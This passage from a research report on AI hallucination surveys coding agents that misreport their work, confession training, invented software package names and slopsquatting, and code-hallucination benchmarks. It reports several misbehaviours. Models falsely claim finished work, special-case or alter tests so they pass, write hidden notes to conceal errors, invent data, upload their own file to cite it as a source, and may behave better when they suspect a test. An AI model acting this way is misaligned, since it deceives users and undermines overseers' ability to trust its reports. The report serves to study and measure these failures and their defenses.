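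Still, at least some of this improvement is probably real, because the gains over o3 are large whether measured per claim or per response. Part of the improvement in the finished product may come from looking things up, which can help even if the model itself contains no more facts and is no better at detecting its own uncertainty.

Error rates haven't fallen steadily. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its replies to one set of health questions were about 12% shorter, and its length-adjusted score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

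This conflicts with a simple version of the satisfaction explanation, in which a model that tries less hard to please should be more accurate. It is also the opposite of what happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be cold. But OpenAI published no comparative measurements of the flattery and changed the length of the replies at the same time, so the update shows only that a developer can aim for less flattery and end up with more errors.

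### Coding agents that misreport their work

A false report is more dangerous when the model can take real actions. Coding agents edit files, run tests and then summarise what they did, often for someone who reads only the summary. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that o3 was deceptive in 47% of coding tasks designed to tempt a model into claiming work it hadn't done, compared with 17% for GPT-5 Thinking.

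An accurate report can also mislead. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), Anthropic described the model's habit of writing code that returned exactly the values the tests expected, usually after it had failed to find a general solution. Sometimes the model changed the tests instead. A report that all tests pass is then true, even though the program doesn't work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests. The first counts misleading statements in an agent's final message about a coding task, including false claims about finished actions, checks, tool access and work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In the second test, the model needs to search for information but the search tool is broken, and Sol failed to admit this in its final message ten times as often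 as Astra.

Users can't work out from ratios how often to expect a false report. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. Both choices should make the rates higher than in ordinary use.

Astra's rates could also be misleadingly low because it may have recognised that it was being tested. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how the model would act elsewhere.

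OpenAI has also disclosed false reports found during its own work. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, during its development, wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users. Some of the notes were instructions to invent missing data. Another system couldn't find the figures it needed to answer a routine question, so it made them up. An unreleased model solved a problem correctly with code, but the request required a web source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it.

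The notes are unusually direct evidence for the fourth claim of the satisfaction explanation, that the model had some internal sign that its answer was doubtful. The model could not have written about hiding an error unless something in it had detected the error. It is less clear why training rewarded concealment. The uploaded file is consistent with a reward for satisfying the terms of a request, which could have come from either a human rater or an automatic marker.

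The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did better than earlier models on difficult unaided tasks but worse on tests of whether it acted as users intended. According to Report's *WSJ* (2026), an article relaying the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model was more prone to deception and did not always report its actions truthfully. OpenAI planned to examine whether its training rewards had scored that behaviour correctly.

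GPT-6.2 followed in November 2026. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes the everyday chat version as hallucinating much less. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for the versions aimed at professional work, which were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." Progress on factual questions therefore can't be taken as progress on honest reporting, because an agent can leave out a failed step without writing anything false.

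### Rewarding a separate confession

If the reward for an answer encourages a model to hide its faults, one remedy is to ask for a separate report of those faults and reward the report on its own. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025).

The model first answers and receives its reward as usual. It then writes a "confession", a report on how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the reward for the original answer. For example, a coding agent that cheats on a test without the grader noticing keeps its reward for passing, and it earns more by admitting the cheating than by denying it. The method depends on admission being the easiest way to score well, which requires a judge that a false confession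 can't easily fool.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this figure combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it concealed the misbehaviour. It could mean that the model misbehaved in 44% of cases and concealed a tenth of them, or that it misbehaved in 8.8% and concealed half. The paper's summary is more restrained, reporting that the model often confessed when its main answer contained lies or left out shortcomings, and that training modestly improved the honesty of confessions.

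These confessions add to the evidence that models can detect faults they don't disclose in their answers. They are weaker evidence than they seem that models detect those faults while writing, because a model can reread its finished answer when it confesses. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that models could judge an answer they were shown.

Training a model to confess doesn't stop the original falsehood. The confession leaves the answer's reward unchanged, so the training doesn't directly reward a more honest answer, and a user who never sees the confession can still be misled. The method is also least useful for honest mistakes. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it had often not recognised that it had done anything wrong. A model can admit that it skipped the tests in a coding task, but not that it invented a dissertation title it takes to be real.

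## Invented software packages

Chatbots and coding agents also make false statements that a simple program can catch, such as naming a software package that doesn't exist. A package is code written for others to reuse, for example to draw charts or read spreadsheets. Programmers download packages from public collections called registries. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Typing "pip install" and a name downloads whatever PyPI has under that name, and "npm install" does the same with npm.

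Invented package names are unusually easy to count because researchers can check whether a package registry lists them. They can check millions of names this way without human raters or a language model as judge. A biography is harder to score because it can be mostly right, and a moral verdict because it can be a matter of opinion.

### Counting 2.23 million names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large count of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested three OpenAI models and 13 that anyone can download. All 16 wrote Python, and 14 also wrote JavaScript.

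About half of the prompts were popular questions on 240 topics from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For the rest, the researchers gave Llama 2 the official descriptions of the most downloaded packages and had it turn each description into a coding task, such as writing Python code that runs a simple web server. Each model answered 19,200 prompts per language, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

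Finding the package names in the code was harder than checking them. Code imports modules, which are the parts of a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model outputs an instruction to install a Python package called "google-protobuf". The module "google.protobuf" exists, but PyPI has no package called "google-protobuf".

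Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from install commands in the answers, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and asked each model which packages would help with the original task. They then checked each name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

The models produced about 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the downloadable models. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best downloadable model, DeepSeek 1B, had a rate of 13.63%.

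The researchers told the models to begin their lists with a package name, which left little room for "I don't know". This doesn't seem to explain the OpenAI models' errors, because the install commands they included without being asked were wrong about as often. GPT-4's rate was 4.04% in these commands and 4.05% overall, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate in the commands was 3.77%. The downloadable models were less consistent. DeepSeek 1B did much worse in its install commands than overall, and DeepSeek 33B did better.

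### The same false name again

To see whether the errors were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the model repeated the false name all ten times, and for 39% it never did. Models mostly invented different names, with 81% of the false names each appearing in only one model's output.

The invented names were rarely misspellings. Only 13.4% of the false Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, while almost half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Real JavaScript packages accounted for 8.7% of the false Python names. Only 0.17% were old packages that PyPI had since removed, though the researchers had expected many.

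### One set of answers, two rates

A package hallucination rate depends on what researchers divide by. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, report two rates for each model. They tested eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For each language, GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 tasks from the descriptions of popular packages, and the eight models had to list packages that would help with each task.

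The smallest DeepSeek model gave 3,024 package names in Python, of which 1,077 were false. Its rate is 35.6% over all names but only 20.7% averaged over prompts. The two calculations are

rate over all names = false names / all names

rate averaged over prompts = average of (false names in a reply / all names in that reply),

where a reply with no package names counts as 0%.

Suppose a model answers three prompts. Its first reply lists eight packages, six of them invented. Its second lists two real packages, and its third lists none. The hallucination rate is 60% when calculated over all ten names, but 25% when averaged over the three prompts (75%, 0% and 0%). The first rate gives more weight to long lists, which often contain more errors. The second is closer to what a user would see on a typical prompt, but a model can lower it by naming no packages.

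The choice of rate also changes the apparent effect of model size. The table gives each model's results over all four languages.

| Model | Over all names | Averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 39.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 1B | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 4B | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 47.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1% | 13.5% |
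| Llama 8B | 29.7% | 26.5% |

When all names are pooled, the larger model in each of the three pairs does better by 18 to 20 points. When results are averaged over prompts, the gain is only about 6 points for Gemma and Qwen and less than 2 for DeepSeek. Much of the apparent benefit of size therefore comes from how the errors are spread across replies. The small DeepSeek model gave the fewest names of all eight, so empty replies probably help its average. Size also doesn't reliably predict performance across families, since Llama 8B, the largest model, did worse than Gemma 4B on both measures. In Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests, DeepSeek 1B did slightly better than DeepSeek 33B.

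### Why Rust and Ruby have higher rates

The eight models' rates over all names average 22% for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust. Djire and colleagues don't test why the rates differ, but one likely reason is that training data contains less Ruby and Rust code, so many real package names rarely appear in it. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of Rust packages, notes that earlier research concentrated on Python and JavaScript and left languages like Rust largely unexplored.

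Another possible reason is that the test is stricter for small registries. A made-up name counts as real if it happens to exist, which is more likely on npm, with about 4.2 million packages, than on a much smaller registry. Of the 76,489 false Python names that Spracklen and colleagues checked against other registries, 6,705 existed on npm, 181 in Rust's registry and 123 in Ruby's. Some of the npm matches come from models confusing the two languages, but the figures show how much registry size could matter. Size can't be the only factor, because Spracklen and colleagues found more false names in JavaScript than in Python.

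### Mistakes in the count

Even a check against a registry can count correct code as hallucinated. Python comes with a standard library of modules, such as "math". Programmers can use these without installing anything, so PyPI doesn't list them. When Djire and colleagues left these modules off their list of valid names, the measured hallucination rate for Python rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that earlier studies made this mistake.

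But the mistake may not have affected Spracklen and colleagues' results much. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov, an independent researcher, at first used their lists to check newer models and found no standard-library modules among the supposed false names. He did find other errors. After checking every name against the live registries in November 2026, he lowered all his earlier rates by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of false names fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group he removed was 189 names of real modules that he had previously treated as packages.

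### Which recent models have results

In April 2026, Churilov gave five models the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used. The table shows his corrected figures for Python and JavaScript combined.

| Model | False names, out of all names | Answers with at least one false name | Prompts with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
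| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks worst in the first column and best in the second because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Those prompts add no names to the first column, but they count in the second as answers without a false name. Churilov ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better at a higher one.

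These models were current in early 2026, but several are small or older versions. Neither Churilov nor the other studies described here tested later flagships such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Churilov also left out agents that can look up a package before recommending it, which is how many programmers now use these models. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

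### When someone registers the name

An invented package usually causes only an error message when a programmer tries to install it. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker uploads harmful code under a name that models often invent, people and agents who follow the models' suggestions will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Checking that the package exists doesn't protect against it, because the attacker has already registered the name.

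Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but he did not inspect most of the others, and some people register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had removed. Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented names public during those six months. People registered the names on it no more often than the others, although his sample was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

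*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Aikido Security researcher Charlie Eriksen, describes how one invented package name, react-codeshift, spread. The name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which help programmers update old code automatically. Aikido elsewhere calls this kind of error hallucination by conflation.

Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 "skills" (instruction files for coding agents) written by a language model to a public GitHub project. At least two of these files told agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and immediately runs it. Other people copied the project, and one translated the instructions into Japanese. By January 2026 this one error had been copied into 237 GitHub repositories, so that count doesn't measure how often models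 invented the name.

On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name himself with a harmless placeholder so that no attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automatic scanners, and then between one and four a day. Downloads of an unused package normally stop after the first day, so he concluded that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package.

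A program that checks names against npm will now count react-codeshift as real. A model trained on those 237 repositories would also have the name in its training text, so repeating it would no longer be a hallucination under a grounding definition.

Even without using a model, people sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, which included running a package that nobody had ever published. A model that recommended that package might be repeating a human error.

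### Retrieval, self-checking and retraining

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two of the downloadable models:

- **Retrieval:** before the model answers, a program finds five statements about real packages that seem relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt.
- **Self-checking:** the model says whether each package it named is valid. If it rejects one, it tries again, up to five times.
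- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train the model further on earlier answers, after removing all the false names.

The table gives the share of all package names that were false.

| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

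Fine-tuning reduced false package names the most, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, the share of problems DeepSeek solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

Self-checking helps only if the model can recognise its mistakes. CodeLlama classified most packages as valid, including ones it had invented, so self-checking helped it very little.

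In Djire and colleagues' tests, retrieval lowered the average hallucination rate over all names from 29.7% to 18.1%. It helped on average in Python and greatly in Ruby and Rust, but it raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models, including Gemma 1B, whose rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. They suspect a problem with how their system searched npm, which suggests that retrieval can raise the rate when the search is poor.

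Self-checking lowered their average to 25.6%. The models did equally well without checking when the researchers turned off randomness, so that each model always chose the most probable next piece of text. This simpler method also gave the best balance between avoiding false names and recommending packages that suited the task.

### Allowing only registered names

PackMonitor, a system that Liu and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, prevents the model from writing an unregistered package name in an install command. When the model begins an install command, PackMonitor compares the package name so far with a list of registered packages and blocks any next piece of text that could not lead to a name on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry.

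Suppose a model has written "npm install react-code" and the only registered package whose name starts with "react-code" is react-codemod. PackMonitor would let the model add "mod" but would set the probability of "shift" to zero, even if the model had rated it more likely. PackMonitor restricts the model only within install commands. The list of registered names is large, with more than 700,000 packages on PyPI alone, so PackMonitor prepares it in advance in a form it can search quickly.

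Liu and colleagues report that PackMonitor reduced the rate to zero in all five models they tested. This result follows from the program's design, because a model cannot write an unlisted name where PackMonitor is active. They also report that it added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not lower the models' HumanEval scores.

Even with that guarantee, a registered package can still be the wrong one for the job, and if PackMonitor blocks the name a model would have written, the model may write the name of an unrelated package instead. PackMonitor also doesn't correct false names in ordinary explanations or in code that imports modules. If its list comes directly from the registry, it will include any malicious package that an attacker has registered, and it would have permitted the name react-codeshift since January 2026. A list of trusted packages would be safer, but someone would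 have to maintain it.

### Could approval be the cause?

Much of the evidence suggests that invented package names come from the text models learn from. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, although the models came from four companies with separate post-training. He suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name or a module name. The models may also apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, "@ember/service" looks like an npm package, but it is a module inside the larger Ember package. Raters at four companies are unlikely to have taught models the same wrong names, though they could have taught all the models to give some name.

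The statistical explanation accounts for part of this. All 16 models in Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests gave more false names on recent topics, which their training text probably covered less well. But package names are less arbitrary than birthdays because they often follow patterns, and a model that has learned the patterns can produce a plausible name that nobody has used. This would also explain why models often repeat the same false name ten times out of ten, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time. A developer therefore can't rely on asking again to catch these errors.

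There is also some evidence that models have an internal sign of doubt. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three correctly judged more than 75% of the names from their own answers. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was about 89%. But as with confessions, a model may recognise an error in a finished answer without having noticed it while writing.

Training with automatic tests could encourage models to invent package names. A program that imports a nonexistent package stops with an error, but one that leaves out a package it needs also fails, so guessing a name doesn't lower the model's score. Human raters who run the code will see the error, but those who only read it may prefer an answer that looks complete but uses an invented package to one that admits a gap.

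None of these studies tested the same model before and after training on human preferences, so they can't show whether that training makes models invent more or fewer packages. OpenAI's models had been through RLHF and invented far fewer package names than the downloadable models, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to RLHF.

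## Invented functions and impossible requests in code

A registry check catches a package that doesn't exist, but it misses many other bugs, such as a call to a function that a real package lacks or a calculation that gives the wrong result. Researchers who measure hallucination in code have to decide which bugs count as hallucinations, and the rates they report depend heavily on that decision.

The Python program below is meant to read a list of prices, add some extra rows, drop rows with missing values and return the average price. It uses pandas, a real package for working with tables.

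```
import pandas as pd

def average_price(path, extra):
    prices = pd.read_csv(path, skip_blank_rows=True)
    prices = prices.append(extra)
    prices = prices.remove_nulls()
    return prices["price"].sum() / (len(prices) - 1)
```

It has four faults:

- **A wrong argument:** `read_csv` is real, but it has no option called `skip_blank_rows`. The real option is `skip_blank_lines`.
- **An outdated interface:** `append` worked in older versions of pandas, but its developers removed it in 2023.
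- **A nonexistent function:** pandas has never had `remove_nulls`. The real function is `dropna`.
- **A logic error:** the last line uses only real features, but it divides by one too few, so the average comes out too high.

### Which faults count

All four faults are hallucinations under the broadest definition. *CodeTD* (2026), which presents a way to spot wrong code before anyone runs it, applies the word to any code that doesn't solve the problem in the prompt. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and treats errors that stop a program as one kind of hallucination.

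In *Delulu*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower definition of hallucination. Their test, in which models fill a gap in existing code, covers only invented methods, invented arguments, undefined variables and nonexistent imports. They leave out logic errors and outdated interfaces because a simple error message can't confirm them, and they describe their results as a lower bound.

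Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count "imaginary features", meaning code that would work if the functions or arguments it uses existed. In practice they count four types of Python error message, so some of the "imaginary" features are only out of date. The outdated `append` produces the same type of message as the invented `remove_nulls`, and one of their own examples, `tf.Session`, was a standard part of the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning package.

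In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish errors from hallucinations in code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program while still using the same packages, functions and methods. If a sorting program has a wrong boundary, the debugger could correct the boundary and keep the sorting method, which is real, so the flaw is an error. Importing a nonexistent module is a hallucination because the debugger would have to replace the module.

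| Fault | *CodeTD* and *CodeHalu* | *Delulu* | Imaginary features | Perfect debugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated interface | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the version |
| Logic error | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hallucinations counted | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

The choice matters just as much in real measurements. Tian and colleagues reported that GPT-4 hallucinated in 33% of their 8,883 samples. They classified about 72% of those cases as logic errors and only about 13% as naming errors, the type that includes invented functions. Counting only naming errors would reduce GPT-4's rate to about 4%. Logic errors also make up about 78% of the incorrect code in *CodeTD*.

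The perfect-debugger test comes closest to the idea of a false statement presented as fact. Calling `remove_nulls` implies that pandas has such a function, while dividing by the wrong number implies nothing about anything outside the program. But models usually explain their code, and if a model says that the program with the wrong divisor returns the average price, that explanation is false. Almost any bug could become a hallucination this way. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, list the difference between a hallucination and a mistake as an open problem. Their own survey blurs the two, since its definition of hallucination requires a fabricated or unsupported element but its categories include faulty logic.

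### Running the code

The most direct way to find wrong code is to run it. In 2024 Tian and colleagues gave programming problems to 17 models, ran the answers against each problem's tests and sorted the common failures into four types:

- **Mapping:** the code mishandles data, for example by asking for the eleventh item in a list of ten.
- **Naming:** it uses an undefined variable, or a property or module that doesn't exist.
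- **Resource:** it runs out of memory or exceeds some other limit.
- **Logic:** it gives the wrong result, or the output degenerates into repetition.

Overall rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4 to 62% for Gemma-7B. These rates are high partly because the researchers built the test from problems that models often failed. The models are also long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

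Ten of the 17 models never imported a nonexistent module in this test, although other researchers found that models of the same period often invented packages. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises that seldom require outside packages, so the models had few chances to invent features of them.

Running code also shows how a program fails, but not why. The pricing program stops at `skip_blank_rows`, so the first run doesn't reveal the other three faults. Tests can also be wrong or incomplete. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 apparent hallucinations from each of three benchmarks and attributed more than a third of those in two benchmarks to unclear prompts. A prompt might, for example, ask for code that handles a "dataset" without specifying the format. A program can also pass every test even if its comments are wrong about how it works.

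### Comparing it with correct solutions

In *Collu-Bench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find exactly where a model goes wrong. For simpler problems, they collected many correct solutions by having nine models write 100 programs each and keeping those that passed the tests. They then standardized the variable names in every program so that naming choices wouldn't count as differences. They compared each incorrect program with all the correct ones and marked the first point where it differed from the closest match.

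In their example, a program checks whether x < y for each pair of numbers when it should check whether x > y. The method marks "<" as the hallucination, but this is an ordinary bug under the perfect-debugger test, because both symbols are real and the fix is trivial. The method can also mark a harmless difference as a hallucination if none of the collected solutions takes the same approach.

The dataset contains 13,234 such cases from 11 models. On average, models gave lower probabilities to the marked pieces of code than to the rest, which suggests some internal uncertainty. This signal was too weak to locate the errors reliably. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to find the errors using these probabilities and other clues, but the programs succeeded at most 33% of the time. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues later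 marked whole lines and trained a detector on the model's internal activity. They report that it substantially outperformed existing methods.

### Checking it without running it

Miranda-Pena and colleagues turned the documentation of Python packages into a grammar, a set of rules that accepts only documented features, such as functions and arguments. This resembles checking a package name against a registry, but documentation is far less complete. The grammar caught only 6% to 20% of invented features. It missed an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`, because the program had imported the function directly and called it without the package's name. It also rejected `tf.int32`, which is real.

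They also used the grammar to block unlisted features while a model was writing, much as PackMonitor blocks unregistered package names. On one of the three benchmarks, imaginary features became rarer in all three small models they tried. On the other two, their rate rose in half the comparisons.

Static analysis tools check a program for errors without running it. Two such tools, Mypy and Pyright, check whether each name and data type matches the information they have about the packages. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried both on code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The first three rows below show Pyright's results on GPT-4's code. Precision is the share of flagged programs that contained an error, and recall is the share of faulty programs that the tool flagged.

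| | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all errors | 50% | 43% | 34% |
| Recall, all errors | 62% | 82% | 20% |
| Recall, imaginary features only | 84% | 71% | 24% |
| Estimated ceiling for static tools | 77% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The researchers estimated the ceiling in the same manual examination by judging whether a static tool could ever catch each case for the right reason. Pyright's recall on DS-1000 exceeds this ceiling because recall also counts flags raised for the wrong reason. In the DS-1000 sample, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 57% of the cases, but only 38% correctly. On ODEX, they flagged 19%, but only 4% correctly.

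Static tools are less reliable when the type of data changes as a program runs, and they can't check whether the code does what the user wanted. With good type information for pandas, Pyright should catch three faults in the pricing program, but the last line should pass its checks.

The paper's abstract says that models used nonexistent features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, which is hard to reconcile with its detailed results. The paper gives rates of 5.4% to 22.2% of responses for three small models, and elsewhere reports 8.1% as a share of errors.

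Another language model can review the code instead. Erfanian and colleagues gave eight models correct and hallucinated versions of the same code, after running both to confirm that only the hallucinated version failed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the hallucinated one in 92% of pairs overall, but in only 83% when the error was a nonexistent import. The weakest reviewer did so in 52% of pairs overall.

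### Requests that no code can satisfy

All of these methods start from a task that has a solution, so a failed test may mean either a bug or an invention. Dasu and colleagues removed this ambiguity by writing 270 requests that no program can satisfy. The right response is usually to point out the problem, and any code that claims to do what was asked is ungrounded. The requests fall into three families:

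- **Theoretical impossibilities:** for example, counting exactly how many different values appear in a stream of data with a fixed amount of memory, however many there are.
- **Plausible things that don't exist:** packages, functions, settings and so on, such as a Rust package called serde_ultra.
- **Typos and other traps:** misspelled package names, packages from the wrong programming language, and familiar problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong. Some of these do have a correct answer, such as using the correctly spelled package.

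Each request came with a note explaining the trap. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests, on which a model that refused everything would do badly. Each differed from an impossible request by a small edit, such as replacing serde_ultra with the real package serde.

They gave all 361 requests to 17 models that anyone can download, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and collected one answer to each request from each model. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and could see the notes while doing so. If a model warned that a task was impossible but wrote the code anyway, the answer counted as a hallucination. The grader agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 answers. This figure may be slightly too high, because one author did the labelling and reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the grader's verdict.

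The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 requests and refused 31%. In the other 15% they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a typo. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution doesn't explain their other refusals.

These percentages come from requests designed to contain a trap, so they don't measure how often ordinary programming answers are wrong. They also include answers that came with a warning, which made up about 19% of the hallucinations. If only false answers presented as fact counted as hallucinations, the overall rate would fall from 54% to about 44%. That estimate is rough, because the grader and the human labels agreed on a model's behaviour, such as whether it gave a warning, only 67% of the time.

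Larger models did better, but much more so on some requests than on others.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that don't exist | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Part of the difference may be because the researchers ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger one did slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) and no better on things that don't exist (80% against 79%).

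Dasu and colleagues also classified the hallucinations by how someone could detect them. In 47% of cases the code tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist, which a registry check or a static tool might catch. In another 43% the code could run, but a comment, a name or the explanation contained a false claim about it. In one such case, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from an Intel manual to support an unsafe way of sharing memory between processors.

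The study tested only downloadable models, so its results may not apply to commercial ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It also didn't test agents that can look up a package before using it.

### Instructions for dotenv-vault-lite

In one of the requests, a user on a deadline wants to use an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables, which are settings such as passwords that a program reads when it starts. The package does not exist, although dotenv and dotenv-vault do. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated.

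DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a version for TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. It also advised users not to publish the file that holds the passwords. That advice is sound, which makes the rest of the answer more believable. An answer like this leaves users open to slopsquatting.

Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate, invented details of this kind. When a user asked how to clean up untrusted web content with the nonexistent package @secure-io/sanitize, the model described the package's options and attributed it to Microsoft, which gives a reader who trusts Microsoft less reason to check.

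Models hallucinated on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% of requests for a correctly spelled npm package that doesn't exist. This resembles what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could suppress a refusal even though the model lacked the requested fact. The same mechanism might explain the package results, but Dasu and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal activity.

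### Pleasing the user or continuing the text

A request for help with dotenv-vault-lite rests on the false premise that the package exists. The satisfaction explanation predicts that models will go along with such requests, because raters may prefer complete instructions to an objection. But a model trained only to predict text might do the same. On the web, a question about how to use a package is usually followed by instructions, because people seldom ask about packages that don't exist.

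If models comply to please the user, pressure such as a deadline or an instruction from a boss might make them comply more often. The kind of document should matter more if they are instead continuing the text in the most plausible way. Dasu and colleagues worded their requests in ten ways, some of which apply pressure. The table shows the hallucination rates for six of these wordings over all 17 models.

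| Wording | Requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| Asked for by a tech lead | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| On a deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Quick question | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| Learning the language | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

Requests that sounded like routine work produced higher hallucination rates than requests that applied pressure. This fits the plausible continuation explanation slightly better, since internal documentation normally describes things that exist. But a model trained to please users might also produce a finished document when asked for documentation, and correct mistakes when a learner asks a question.

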